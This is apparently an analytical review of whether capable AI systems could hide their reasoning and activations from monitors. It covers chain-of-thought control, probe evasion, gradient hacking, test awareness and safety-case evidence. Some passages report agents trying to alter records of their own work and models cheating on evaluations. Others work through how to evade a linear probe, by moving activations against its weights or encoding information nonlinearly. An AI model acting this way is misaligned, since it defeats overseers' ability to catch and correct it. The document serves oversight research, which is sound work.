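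The card player from the earlier section moved his lips to keep count of the cards. Once he can count silently, he can keep his lips still or whistle. Similarly, Astra may have gained control over its written reasoning because it came to need that reasoning less.

OpenAI has also seen no evidence that Astra can conceal reasoning it needs for a task inside ordinary, unrelated text, which fits this explanation. So for text, something like FAR.AI's load-bearing argument has held up so far, because Astra controls its reasoning best when the task doesn't depend on that reasoning.

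### Less informative text without any instruction

Astra's reasoning also became less useful to monitors when nobody asked the model to control it. OpenAI gave a second model, the monitor, only the chain of thought and asked it what Astra had done, for example whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra more often left out or weakened the evidence that the monitor needed. Astra sometimes wrote almost no reasoning. The gap between the two models was smaller when the reasoning was longer.

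Length did not fully explain why Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. On one set of health questions, it remained harder to monitor even when it was just as long. A patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to these questions, but the written reasoning made the conclusion look independent of that opinion. However, a monitor that read only Astra's actions and final answers did better than it had on Sol, partly because Astra's answers to the health questions acknowledged the patient's opinion more often.

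Most of this looks like a passive obstacle, in which the model wrote less because it needed to write less, and the monitor lost information as a result. The model's control over its written reasoning may have contributed in some cases, but these tests can't separate its effect from that of the general shift towards shorter reasoning.

### AISI's December report

AISI had expected some decline. In May 2026 it published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report on how oversight might weaken that drew on 25 interviews with experts. It then tracked the properties that monitoring depends on as it tested new models. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

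凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that without written steps, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems of about 6 minutes. These December figures are somewhat higher than the ones AISI gave in September, which compared Astra only with Sol. Both sets show a large increase, roughly sevenfold in December's and almost ninefold in September's.

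The December study also tested whether models could leave specified content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reported that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep doing so when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI had also seen control weaken over longer texts in September. It limited the December finding to cases where models were explicitly instructed, and gave no figures for how often they do anything similar in ordinary use.

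The trend probably didn't end with Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in September that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor, Axios reported.

### How far the precedent carries to activations

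Overseers use both written reasoning and activations to find out what a model's answer leaves out. A model can gain control over either without training aimed at it. Astra learned to shape its reasoning even though, as far as OpenAI can tell, nothing significant in its training graded that reasoning directly. The Olmo models gained more control over their activations during pre-training, which didn't reward it either. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's control over its activations will stay the same just because they never train it against a probe.

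Measured activation control has not risen with model size or release date, but it could still jump. Control over written reasoning hadn't clearly risen either until shortly before it jumped. GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the March study had linked more reinforcement learning to less control. The increase then appeared in Sol but not in Terra. Tests on a couple of dozen open-weight models could easily miss a change that appears first in one company's most capable model, and no one has published a score for how well Astra controls its activations.

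Activations are also probably harder to control than text. Training rewards models for writing answers the way users ask, such as in a certain style, without certain words or below a certain length. A chain of thought consists of the same kind of tokens, which the model produces in the same way. Models could already write a lowercase answer, so the skill only had to spread from the answer to the reasoning. Models have no similar skill that could spread to their activations. Ordinary training changes activations constantly, but it doesn't reward a model for putting them into a form that a user asked for.

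A model also gets feedback from the text it writes, because each token becomes part of its input. If a capital letter slips into a lowercase text, the model can detect the error and return to lowercase. Its later processing can also draw on its earlier activations, but these don't include the score a particular probe would give them. Baldelli and colleagues supplied such a score, but it hardly helped.

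The most important difference between controlling text and controlling activations is that a model that stops reasoning in text has to do that reasoning in its activations, which white-box monitors inspect. When Astra solves a half-hour problem without writing anything down, every intermediate step it uses must still exist somewhere in the network. Gurnee and colleagues' arithmetic example shows this on a small scale: the intermediate results "nine" and "seven" were missing from the text but appeared in the Jacobian lens. If the growth of internal reasoning explains most of Astra's control over its text, the same process won't give it control over its activations.

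It could still make the activations harder to interpret. The computation might take forms that current tools miss, as the lens already misses some well-practised computations. Redwood Research suggests that models that reason a lot without text might drift from human patterns of thought, because human language no longer constrains them. That drift would be another passive obstacle, because tools that translate activations into English words would probably work less well.

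The precedent is therefore stronger evidence against premise 3 of the reassuring inference, that the inability will persist, than for any particular forecast. It shows that a capable laboratory can measure an inability carefully, find trends that suggest it will last, and see it largely disappear a few models later. Activation control may not follow the same path, because text had advantages that activations lack. The precedent is also a single case, chosen partly because the inability disappeared. Other limits in the same tests have lasted longer, including the difficulty of keeping control over very long reasoning. The section "How much the present evidence should count" considers how much to discount present evidence because of such cases.

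OpenAI noticed the change because it had kept running the same test. It now says it won't accept a further loss of monitoring beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. A developer who wants to rely on activation monitoring instead would need a similar series of scores for activation control, starting before the monitors become essential. Without earlier scores from the same model family, the first sign that control had increased might be a monitor that stopped working.

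## What could differ in a strategically capable system

None of the experiments so far involved a system that was clearly strategically capable. The next best thing is to ask why present models fall short of each of the four conditions for deliberate evasion (motive, expectation, control and capacity), and whether those reasons would still hold for a strategically capable system.

### Motive

The models that Anthropic's tools detected recognising tests without saying so had little reason to hide it. Strategic ability alone wouldn't give a system a reason, since it could be very good at predicting its overseers and have nothing to hide from them. But safety researchers worry about systems that do have something to hide, and those would have a motive that the tested models lacked.

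Present models sometimes try to hide things because of a test score, without any long-term plan against people. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents looked for ways to alter the records of their own work because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read them. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, adds in a summary under the same title that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The agents were trying to change written records, so the incident does not show whether they could change their activations.

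The lack of natural motives also makes present tests harder to interpret. Researchers who study deception usually have to create it by instructing or training a model to lie. Smith and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that such a model may not hold the belief it is supposedly lying about. If it doesn't, a detector that reports nothing hasn't missed a lie, and a detector that raises an alarm may have picked up something other than deception. *Did you lie?* (2026), by Alan Cooney, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving, adds new evidence for this concern, including tests of whether a supposed belief carries over to new situations.

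A system with its own reasons to lie would know the truth it was hiding. FAR.AI argues that this should make its lies easier to detect than artificial ones, because the system would need a strong representation of that truth. But a detector trained on artificial lies might have learned to detect the wrong thing.

### Expectation

A system that plans around its overseers would probably expect them to look inside it. It wouldn't need proof to act on that expectation, since the agents in METR's investigation acted on a false belief about their scorer.

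In present experiments, the prompt usually gives the model its reason to hide. Kowalski and colleagues point out that an ordinary transcript monitor would immediately catch the models in their benchmark, because the instruction to hide a thought is in the prompt. A strategically capable system would have to give itself that instruction, possibly without writing it down.

Expecting to be monitored helps a model hide something in its text much more than in its activations. The model can read the same words as the monitor, so it can go over a draft, predict how a suspicious reader would interpret it, and change the sentence that gives it away. A language model is especially well placed to do this because the monitor is often another language model that will react much as it would.

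To hide its activations from a probe, a system would need information about which layer the probe reads and which direction it uses.

The two-number probe from the first section shows how much knowing the probe's weights matters. It scores an activation (x, y) as 2x + y and flags anything above 5.5, so a dishonest text at (3, 2) scores 8 and is flagged. Suppose the system can move this activation a distance of 2 in any direction. If it knows the weights, it can move the activation directly against them, which lowers the score by 2 × √5, or about 4.5, to about 3.5, below the threshold. If it picks a direction at random, it evades the probe about 31% of the time.

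Real activations have thousands of entries, and with that many dimensions a random direction is nearly always almost perpendicular to the probe's. With 4,000 entries and weights of the same overall length, a random move of length 2 would typically change the score by only about 0.07, which is too little to be useful.

But a system might be able to evade a monitor just by knowing what it detects. A probe for deception presumably detects something close to the model's own representation of deception, and present models can strengthen a named concept without knowing its direction. Still, this knowledge doesn't seem to be enough for present models. Baldelli and colleagues found that telling models what a monitor detected did not help them lower its score and sometimes made them do worse, even when they could reason first.

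Baldelli and colleagues consider their conditions artificially easy because the models saw their own score after every turn, which a deployed system normally wouldn't. A model that fails with that help should also fail without it, which is reassuring about models of this kind. But the researchers don't rule out that larger and more capable models would do better.

A strategically capable system might also have better sources of information about its monitoring than a conversation. Its training data might include public descriptions of monitoring methods, and if it worked as an agent on AI research, it might have access to its developer's monitoring tools. Developers can limit this by keeping the details of a probe away from the system, and they can easily replace the probe.

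### Control, and whether a plan has to show

FAR.AI argues that concealment will stay hard because a deceptive system must represent both the truth and its own deception. Part of this claim follows from how a transformer works. Suppose a system reports honestly when an auditor will check the report and falsifies it when nobody will. The words it writes then depend on whether a check is coming. Everything that affects the next word passes through the activations, so at some point before the system writes the false word, the activations must carry the information that nobody will check. If the system has to avoid contradicting itself later, it must also keep track of what happened or be able to work it out again.

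Strategic ability strengthens this argument, because a plan that adapts to the auditor and stays consistent over hundreds of steps needs much more internal computation than a reflexive denial.

Jordan Taylor, a researcher at AISI, observes that auditors of present models can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of having it. Faults the model isn't aware of, such as a harmful response that only a rare trigger sets off, are usually much harder to catch. A system carrying out a deliberate plan would presumably be aware of the plan.

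A long plan also gives a monitor more chances to catch it, but how much this helps depends on whether those chances are independent. If a monitor had an independent 1% chance of catching the plan at each step, it would catch a 500-step plan more than 99% of the time. The chances probably aren't independent, because if the plan takes a form that the monitor can't read, the monitor is likely to miss it at every step.

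The main reply to FAR.AI's argument is that the information must be somewhere in the activations, but it doesn't have to be in the form the monitor learned to detect. Suppose a model has just two activations, and honest texts give (0, 0) or (1, 1) while dishonest texts give (0, 1) or (1, 0). The honest and dishonest averages are both (0.5, 0.5), so subtracting one from the other gives no direction.

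No other choice of weights works either. Whatever the weights, the two honest scores add up to the same total as the two dishonest scores, so the dishonest ones can't both be higher. A linear probe would fail here however often its builders refitted it. Yet the network can still use the information, because a later layer could compute

x + y − 2xy

which is 0 for both honest texts and 1 for both dishonest ones. A monitor that can multiply could compute it too. FAR.AI's team acknowledges the limitation that linear probes can only extract features that lie along a direction.

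A network that stores information this way needs extra computation to decode it before using it. The example also doesn't show how a network would come to do this.

Evidence from real models partly supports each side. Removing Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of being in a test changed its behaviour, so at least some of what a monitor reads affects what the model does. New linear probes could also still read the models that had trained against refitted probes, so those models hadn't moved the information into a form like the one in the example. On the other hand, some models that learned to evade one set of monitors could also evade monitors that weren't used in their training, and the Jacobian lens misses some information that a model demonstrably uses.

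Present models have learned to evade monitors only through training, so it matters a good deal whether a strategically capable system could influence its own training. Kowalski and colleagues mention one possible way, known as gradient hacking. The signals that adjust a network's weights during training depend on its activations, so a system that controls its activations could in principle steer how training changes it. The benchmark doesn't test for this, and it seems unlikely at the level of control present models have over their activations.

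A system might also store parts of its plan elsewhere instead of holding all of it in its activations. Today's agents keep notes and exchange messages in text, which overseers can read. AISI warns that this may not last, because some experts expect future architectures to reason entirely inside the network. Future systems might also store memories as vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions. A monitor that reads activations would still have access to whatever the system was using at a given moment, but the monitor's builders would have to keep up with a network that changed during use.

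### Capacity

A more capable system might have enough spare capacity to do its task and hide something as well. The polynomial experiment from Kowalski and colleagues is a small piece of evidence for this, since Gemma 3 27B kept an irrelevant concept active without solving fewer problems. But as the problems got harder, the activation of 29 concepts that the prompt hadn't mentioned rose too, so the requested concept stood out less. This decline was clear for 13 of the 30 concepts tested. Harder problems seem to have made the model's control less precise, and hiding one particular thing from a monitor would probably require precision.

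In the copying task, the requested concept was strongest at punctuation marks and small words such as "the". Kowalski and colleagues suggest that the network has spare capacity at these tokens because it needs little computation there to copy correctly. If so, the capacity for concealment depends on how demanding the task is at each token as well as on the size of the network.

A more capable system doesn't automatically have more spare capacity for hiding its internals, because people give it harder work. If that work takes it near the limit of its abilities, it has little left over. But a strategically capable system could behave perfectly on difficult tasks and wait for an easy one to act on its plan. Testing whether a model can hide something while solving the hardest problems would then be misleadingly reassuring.

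Concealment also takes extra work. A system that lies consistently has to keep track of the truth, the false version, and what its overseers already know. To hide from a white-box monitor, it also has to disguise all three. GPT-6 Astra can solve half-hour mathematics problems without writing anything down, which suggests that frontier models can do a lot of reasoning internally, but it is unknown whether they could use any of that ability for concealment.

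According to the load-bearing argument, a system would find it hardest to hide whatever the task depends on, unless it learned to do the same work in another way. Of the four conditions, capacity has the least evidence for or against it. Nobody has shown how the difficulty of hiding a thought that a model needs changes as models get better.

### How much to expect from white-box methods

FAR.AI's team believes white-box methods are more promising for detecting deception, partly because the current approach may fail as systems become more capable. Developers now mostly use one language model to check another. If the checking model is as capable as the one it checks, developers may be unable to verify that it is trustworthy. If it is weaker and trustworthy, a more capable model might fool it. The team built an example of each problem. One model approved dangerous answers when a copy of itself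 had written them, and another persuaded a weak monitor to accept bad code.

A linear probe avoids both problems. It has no goals that another system could appeal to, and it doesn't need to be very capable itself because it uses the representations of the model it monitors. This advantage would matter most with a strategically capable system, but it may not extend to more elaborate tools. For instance, a natural language autoencoder is built from copies of the model under study, so an overseer would have to consider whether those copies could share the model's goals.

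The team's claims are more modest than the paper's title suggests. They say that nobody has properly studied how far probes can be trusted on unfamiliar data, and that deploying an untrusted model with only a lie detector as protection still seems risky. They hope lie detectors will improve testing. At present, a deceptive model might pass its evaluations and reach users, and developers would have no second chance. With a good lie detector, they could find the failure, change the training and try again.

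Neel Nanda, having previously believed the opposite, argued in May 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. His reasons were that the tools make errors, networks pack many features into the same activations, and it is very hard to prove that something is absent. An auditor who finds no sign of deception therefore can't easily tell whether there is none or the tools missed it. These problems would exist even if models weren't hiding anything.

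Nanda thinks that people who turn to interpretability because behavioural tests are unreliable want a high reliability that interpretability can't provide either. By high reliability he means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he doubts any current approach will achieve that for superintelligent systems. He still wants interpretability in a portfolio of methods, because its errors may differ from those of behavioural tests and it could help a lot with the powerful systems that come before superintelligence.

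Nanda and FAR.AI's team disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The team addresses which methods deserve more research, while Nanda addresses how much confidence anyone should have in the result. White-box methods could be the best available tools for detecting deception and still give far less than 99.9% confidence.

Early evidence suggests that activations can become harder to read even when a model does nothing to hide them. In a 2025 experiment on prompted sandbagging, UK AISI found that its white-box monitor was less accurate on Llama 3.3 70B than on a smaller model. One reason was that the larger model had a harder task and made honest mistakes more often, which the monitor confused with deliberate ones. But accuracy also fell on simple tasks, and the researchers didn't know why. *Did you lie?* cites an earlier finding that a type of probe did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku after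 working on other models, which could be due to that model's capability or just its peculiarities. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, but neither fits the idea that more capable models are automatically easier to read.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), the full version of AISI's May 2026 report, concludes from the expert interviews and a literature review that present oversight depends on properties AI systems happen to have now. These include internal representations that humans can interpret, reasoning in text, and a limited ability to game evaluations. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could weaken. It describes white-box methods as a promising backstop that isn't yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

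The experts disagreed about several of these possibilities, including whether reasoning inside the network will replace reasoning in text, and how far models will develop concepts that humans don't share. The ratings of likelihood and severity are judgements, not measurements. They apply to the period before AI systems fully automate AI research, so the report makes no claim about how well oversight would work on systems far more capable than people.

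Taylor, who says he is not speaking for AISI or the experts, comments that "we might be playing on easy-mode today". He thinks overseers can usually catch present models that misbehave deliberately, and that the main threat is growing capability, including models' awareness of their situation and their ability to subvert oversight. This seems to fit the evidence on motive and expectation, but on control and capacity, overseers may be protected for longer because monitors are hard to evade.

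### What overseers can improve

A future system would face different monitors from today's. Kowalski and colleagues used off-the-shelf tools that nobody had trained to resist evasion. A developer can make evasion harder by training a probe on difficult cases and on text that the monitored model wrote. But real monitors have to work at a false-alarm rate far below the 1% allowed in the benchmark, which makes evasion easier. The researchers don't know which effect is larger.

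Using several tools helps only if they fail in different cases. Suppose three monitors each miss 20% of lies. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same lie only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Now suppose 10% of lies take a form none of the monitors can detect, and failures on the rest are independent. If each monitor still misses 20% overall, all three now miss the same lie about 10% of the time. Adding a similar fourth monitor would make almost no difference.

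The benchmark included four types of monitor: probes, the Jacobian lens, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. All four usually detected nothing when a model had been told not to think about a concept. The concept may have been absent, so this doesn't show whether the four would fail together. Taylor recommends research into which monitoring methods are likely to fail for the same reasons.

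Overseers can also keep some monitors out of training. *Loss of Oversight* advises developers not to train on their most informative and fragile sources of evidence, so that these remain an independent check. Training doesn't directly optimise a model to evade monitors that were left out of it, but models in some experiments evaded such monitors anyway, so this isn't a complete defence.

A developer who keeps a system's weights and a complete record of its inputs and outputs can recompute its activations later and examine them with tools that didn't exist when the system acted. The system would therefore have to hide its plan from future monitors as well as present ones. This later examination works only if the system can't alter the record, which METR's findings suggest developers shouldn't assume.

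Refitting probes may be the most useful improvement, because refitted probes can track a representation as it changes. But refitting needs labelled examples, and a strategically capable system could make these hard to get. Developers can ask it to lie and record its activations, but a lie told on request may produce different activations from a lie told for the system's own purposes. They could instead use lies they have caught, but those come only from cases where deception failed. A probe refitted on either kind of example could score well on every test its developers can devise and still miss lies that the system tells for its own purposes without being caught.

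The published experiments test each of these improvements separately, if at all. Some refit the probe during training, some try monitors the model hasn't encountered, and some compare several tools. None combines them against a model that has its own reason to hide something and can choose when to hide it.

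## How much the present evidence should count

Every experiment described so far is only indirect evidence about strategically capable systems. Some should change our minds a little, and others hardly at all. We can use Bayes' rule to help tell them apart, by asking how probable each result would have been if we were wrong.

### Likelihood ratios

Take the claim that future strategically capable systems will be readable, meaning that the white-box monitors of their time will usually detect what they try to hide. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 75% chance is odds of 3. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

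odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if the claim is true / probability if it is false)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the observation tells us nothing about the claim.

Every number in the table is illustrative, including the starting point of 50%. No study measured them, and readers should put in their own.

| Observation | Probability if the claim is true (illustrative) | Probability if it is false (illustrative) | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes |
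|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models are readable when nothing rewards hiding | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 51% |
| Models fail to hide when told to and given feedback | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| Fresh probes still work after training against probes | 0.75 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 71% |
| Models evade monitors under direct optimisation | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 40% |

In the second row, for example, the odds go from 1 to 1.6, and 1.6 / (1 + 1.6) is 62%.

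If present models have no reason to hide their internals, our ability to read them is very weak evidence that future models will be readable too. Present models would probably be readable even if future ones will hide their internals when they have a reason to. Failing to hide them despite feedback is stronger evidence, because if later models are going to be good at hiding, some of that skill might already have appeared. But present models could also just be too weak to have it.

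The third row has the largest effect, and its 0.3 is arguably too low. That study trained small models only briefly, so fresh probes might have survived even if much longer training would have defeated them. With 0.6 in place of 0.3, the observation raises a starting probability of 50% only to 56%. The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who begins at 20% and accepts the original numbers ends at 38%.

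### Why the ratios can't simply be multiplied

Multiplying all four ratios gives about 2.8, which would raise a probability of 50% to 74%. This would be correct only if the results were independent of each other once we knew whether the claim was true. If they aren't, the ratio for the second result should use its probabilities given the first.

Suppose two teams run the same kind of feedback experiment on the same models, and both find that the models fail to hide their internals. Applying the likelihood ratio of 1.6 twice would raise the probability of the claim from 50% to 72%. But after the first failure we would expect the second either way, say with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false. The second study's ratio is then only 1.06, and the two studies together raise the probability to 63%.

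The real studies overlap a good deal. Six of the ten models that Baldelli and colleagues tested are also in the benchmark by Kowalski and colleagues, and both teams look mostly at directions in the residual stream. The pessimistic evidence has the same problem. *Neural Chameleons* shares three of its four authors with Bailey and colleagues' stress test, and *RL-Obfuscation* also shares an author with it, Jenner.

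The product also depends on whether we count related studies separately or as a group. If we enter the three stress tests separately, at 0.67 each, the total drops from 74% to 55%, although we have learned nothing new. A safer method is to group studies that share models and methods, then ask how surprising their combined results would be if the claim were false.

### What a run of clean tests can show

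Researchers often support a claim of inability with a long run of tests in which nothing went wrong. If a model evades the monitor in a share p of cases, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no evasion in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If n independent tests show no evasion, we can be 95% confident that the rate of evasion is below about 3/n. With 300 tests, that bound is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests, all without evasion.

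The bound applies only to the population that the testers sampled. None of the eight models in Baldelli and colleagues' test learned to lower a safety monitor's score. The approximation is poor for so few models, and the exact bound is 31%. So even if the eight were a random sample of present open-weight models, nearly a third of such models could be able to learn to do this. The eight weren't a random sample, and the population contains no strategically capable systems.

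Repeating a test on one model doesn't enlarge the sample of models. In 500 trials, Kowalski and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B not to think about a concept, and a natural language autoencoder never named the concept. The 3/n rule would put the rate of naming below 0.6%. But the trials cover only ten concepts, so for concepts in general the sample size is closer to ten than to 500, and the bound rises to 26%. Even that bound would apply only to concepts like bread and not to deception.

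External validity, or whether a result holds outside the test, is particularly hard to establish here because a system that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Apollo Research (2026) argues that such awareness undermines evaluations as evidence and becomes harder to detect as models become more capable. According to 凤凰网科技, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test. The experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about whether honeypots, tests that tempt a model to misbehave, give meaningful evidence.

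### Hiding that nobody sees

A model that hides successfully gives the same reading as one with nothing to hide. Suppose 10 of 100 models hide something, and the tool misses 9 of them and raises no false alarms. The auditors see 99 clean results and one catch, but 9 of the 99 clean models are hiding something. The auditors learn very little from a clean result, since it lowers the probability that a model is hiding something only from 10% to 9.1%.

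If the tool had missed only one of the ten models that were hiding something, the auditors would have seen 91 clean results, and only one of those models (1.1%) would have been hiding anything. So a clean result can be good evidence that a model is hiding nothing, if the tool would probably have detected anything hidden. The auditors can't learn how probable detection was from the audit itself.

AISI may have undercounted cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute found cheating in 14.1% of runs by GPT-5.4 and 7.8% of runs by Claude Mythos Preview. The institute treats these figures as lower bounds because its monitor, another language model, may have missed some cases. It is also uncertain which of the two models cheated more often. If the monitor caught all of GPT-5.4's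 cheating but only 55% of Mythos Preview's, the two cheated about equally often.

### Inabilities that lapse

If models that lack an ability have a 30% chance of gaining it with each new generation, the probability that they still lack it after three generations is 0.7³, or 0.34. That probability is 0.73 if the chance per generation is 10%, and 0.13 if it is 50%. These rates are also illustrative, since nobody has measured one for activation control.

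The history of written reasoning suggests that the rate isn't tiny. OpenAI ran an automated search for prompts that would increase models' control over their chain of thought, and found that the gains transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction. That was a serious attempt to find a hidden ability, yet control rose sharply a few models later. OpenAI's *Monitoring monitorability* also found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the frontier scale of its time. That finding may well have been right about reinforcement learning, but it would have been too optimistic as a forecast for GPT-6 Astra.

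Some inabilities may depend on choices that developers can reverse. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had more control over its reasoning than its successors. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues guess that this may be because its developer put optimisation pressure on the reasoning text and later stopped. If so, a developer could bring the control back by changing the training again.

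A constant rate is too simple, though, because we don't know whether models' inability to hide their internals is durable or fragile. Suppose the two are equally likely, and that a durable inability has a 5% chance of ending in each generation and a fragile one 55%. The average chance for the first generation is still 30%, but the chance of the inability lasting three generations rises to 47%. If it lasts that long, we should be about 90% sure that it is durable, and the chance of it ending in the next generation falls to about 10%. Finding no hiding in three successive generations is therefore much stronger evidence than finding none in three tests of the same model.

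Someone who expects present inabilities to lapse in later models should change the likelihoods in the first table instead of applying a second discount afterwards. If inabilities often lapse, present models would often fail to hide their internals even if their successors will succeed, so the 0.5 in the second row should be higher. At 0.7, present models' failure raises the probability that future models will also fail from 50% to only 53%.

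### How safety cases treat inability

Developers already have a framework for claims of this kind, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case based on inability, the argument that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that developers had relied mainly on arguments like this.

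*Safety Cases* (2024) sets demanding requirements for the standard argument that a model is incapable of causing harm. A red team, playing the attacker, lists the strategies that could lead to harm and designs proxy tasks that a model would have to manage before it could carry them out. The model must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning on them. The developer must also argue that fine-tuning reliably brings out hidden abilities, that the red team is good enough at finding strategies, and that the model will stay incapable through any changes during deployment.

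The claim that present models cannot hide their internals doesn't meet this standard. Neither Kowalski and colleagues nor Baldelli and colleagues fine-tuned their models. In the stress tests, researchers did, and some models learned to evade some monitors. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that present models have not been able to hide a thought they are using when asked to without being fine-tuned for it. A safety case also covers one system during one period of use, so it doesn't support a claim about that system's successors.

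*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* mentions another possible route, in which the argument rests on an understanding of the system rather than on failed tests. FAR.AI's load-bearing argument could become a case of that kind if researchers could show how much performance a model must give up to hide a thought, which nobody can currently do.

Google DeepMind has tried to argue that its models are unable to scheme, which means pursuing hidden goals while deceiving overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concludes that the case does not yet justify this claim in the strong form stated. DeepMind tested for stealth and for situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. According to the review, a poor result doesn't show whether a model lacks this awareness or has it and chose not to act on it.

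The review describes the argument as partly circular. Even a modestly aware model could underperform on such tests and would have reason to, so the results are reliable only if the model lacks the ability being tested. A test of activation control could have the same problem, because a model that could hide its activations and didn't want its developers to know would get a low score. This is an unlikely explanation for the two GPT-OSS models' low scores, but a plausible one for low scores from the future models that the reassuring inference is about.

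### What would make the evidence stronger

The objections so far suggest four improvements.

- **Known hidden facts.** Testers who plant the secret themselves can count how often the tool misses it. In the audit example, that count would have revealed the 90% miss rate behind the 99 clean results.
- **A real incentive and feedback.** A model that gains by hiding, and learns whether it succeeded, can't fail merely because it never tried.
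- **Refitted monitors.** A frozen probe may stop working because scores have shifted past its threshold. If a refitted probe fails too, the model may really have put the information out of its reach.
- **Repetition across generations.** Only a series of tests can show whether an inability lasts.

Instructing a model to evade monitoring is a weak substitute for giving it an incentive to, because the model can refuse. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's December tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused 64% of all runs and got past a monitor of its actions in 45% of the runs it attempted. Counting the refusals as failures would have lowered the success rate to about 16% and understated the model's ability to evade the monitor.

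The table ranks the kinds of study by these criteria, from most to least informative about deliberate hiding.

| Rank | Kind of study | Known hidden fact? | Incentive and feedback? | Refitted monitor? | Repeated across generations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training against a monitor that researchers refit | Partly; they know the behaviour, but planted no secret | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Training against a frozen monitor | Partly, as above | Yes | No | No |
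| 3 | Instruction with a score as feedback (Baldelli and colleagues) | Partly; the sentence is false, but the model didn't choose it | Feedback, but no real incentive | No | A few pairs of related models |
| 4 | Instruction without feedback (Kowalski and colleagues) | No; the model doesn't need the concept | Neither | No | Yes, in open-weight families |
| 5 | Audit of a model with a planted objective | Yes | Only for hiding it in text | No | No |
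| 6 | Readings from models under no pressure | No | Neither | No | No |

The fourth and fifth places are close because an audit of a planted objective is better for estimating what a tool misses, but the benchmark at least involves instructing the model to change its activations. The top two rows contain evidence for both sides because they include the probe-training experiments and the stress tests. OpenAI's tests of written reasoning have the best replication record, but they don't involve activations.

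No published study meets all four criteria. One that did would plant a fact that the model needs for its task, reward the model for concealing it, refit the monitors throughout, and repeat the procedure on each generation. The probability that the monitors keep working for three generations might be 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.15 if it is false (these numbers are again illustrative). If they did keep working, a 50% credence in the claim would rise to 82%, and if they didn't, it would fall to 26%. Because either result would change our credence this much, the study would be more informative than another hundred readings from models under no pressure.

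### What to measure for each new model

Several organisations want regular measurements, though mostly of what monitors can learn from a model's text and actions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends standards for measuring how well overseers can monitor written reasoning in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). The Forum wants developers to use the results when deciding how to build and release a model.

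AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. AISI already tracks monitorability in new models, and some developers publish their own findings. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions.

The monitors need testing too. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests using measurements of monitor performance to decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs.

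Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* asks companies to measure what models can do without written reasoning. A change in design or training that raises this ability much more than overall ability would be a warning sign. The proposal also asks companies to share evidence about monitorability regularly and let third parties review it, which would reduce the risk that a developer reports only the tests that went well.

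Kowalski and colleagues make the most specific proposal for activations. They want activation control to be a standing evaluation, like those for dangerous capabilities, with concrete thresholds that a new generation of models might cross. Their examples are the ability to time a change in activations sharply within a sentence and the ability to confine it to a chosen layer. They doubt that current monitors would still work against a model with either ability. They also ask developers not to train models against activation monitors or the benchmark, since this might hide the ability without removing it. Such training would also make the benchmark useless for tracking control across generations, because nobody could tell whether a low score meant weak control or better concealment.

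A standing evaluation that only copied the present benchmark would meet the criterion of repetition but leave the other gaps open.

### Holding pessimists to the same standard

The pessimistic inference draws on studies near the top of the ranking, but in the first table successful evasion lowers a 50% probability only to 40%. An optimiser aimed directly at a monitor might defeat it in either kind of future, so its success isn't strong evidence for either one. It would be much stronger evidence if a model evaded refitted monitors after ordinary training that wasn't aimed at evasion.

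External validity is a problem for pessimists too, since a stress test that defeats an interpretability method doesn't establish how often models would evade it under other conditions. Developers may also fix the flaw that the test exploited. If they had a 30% chance of fixing it in each generation of models, they would have about a 66% chance of fixing it within three generations.

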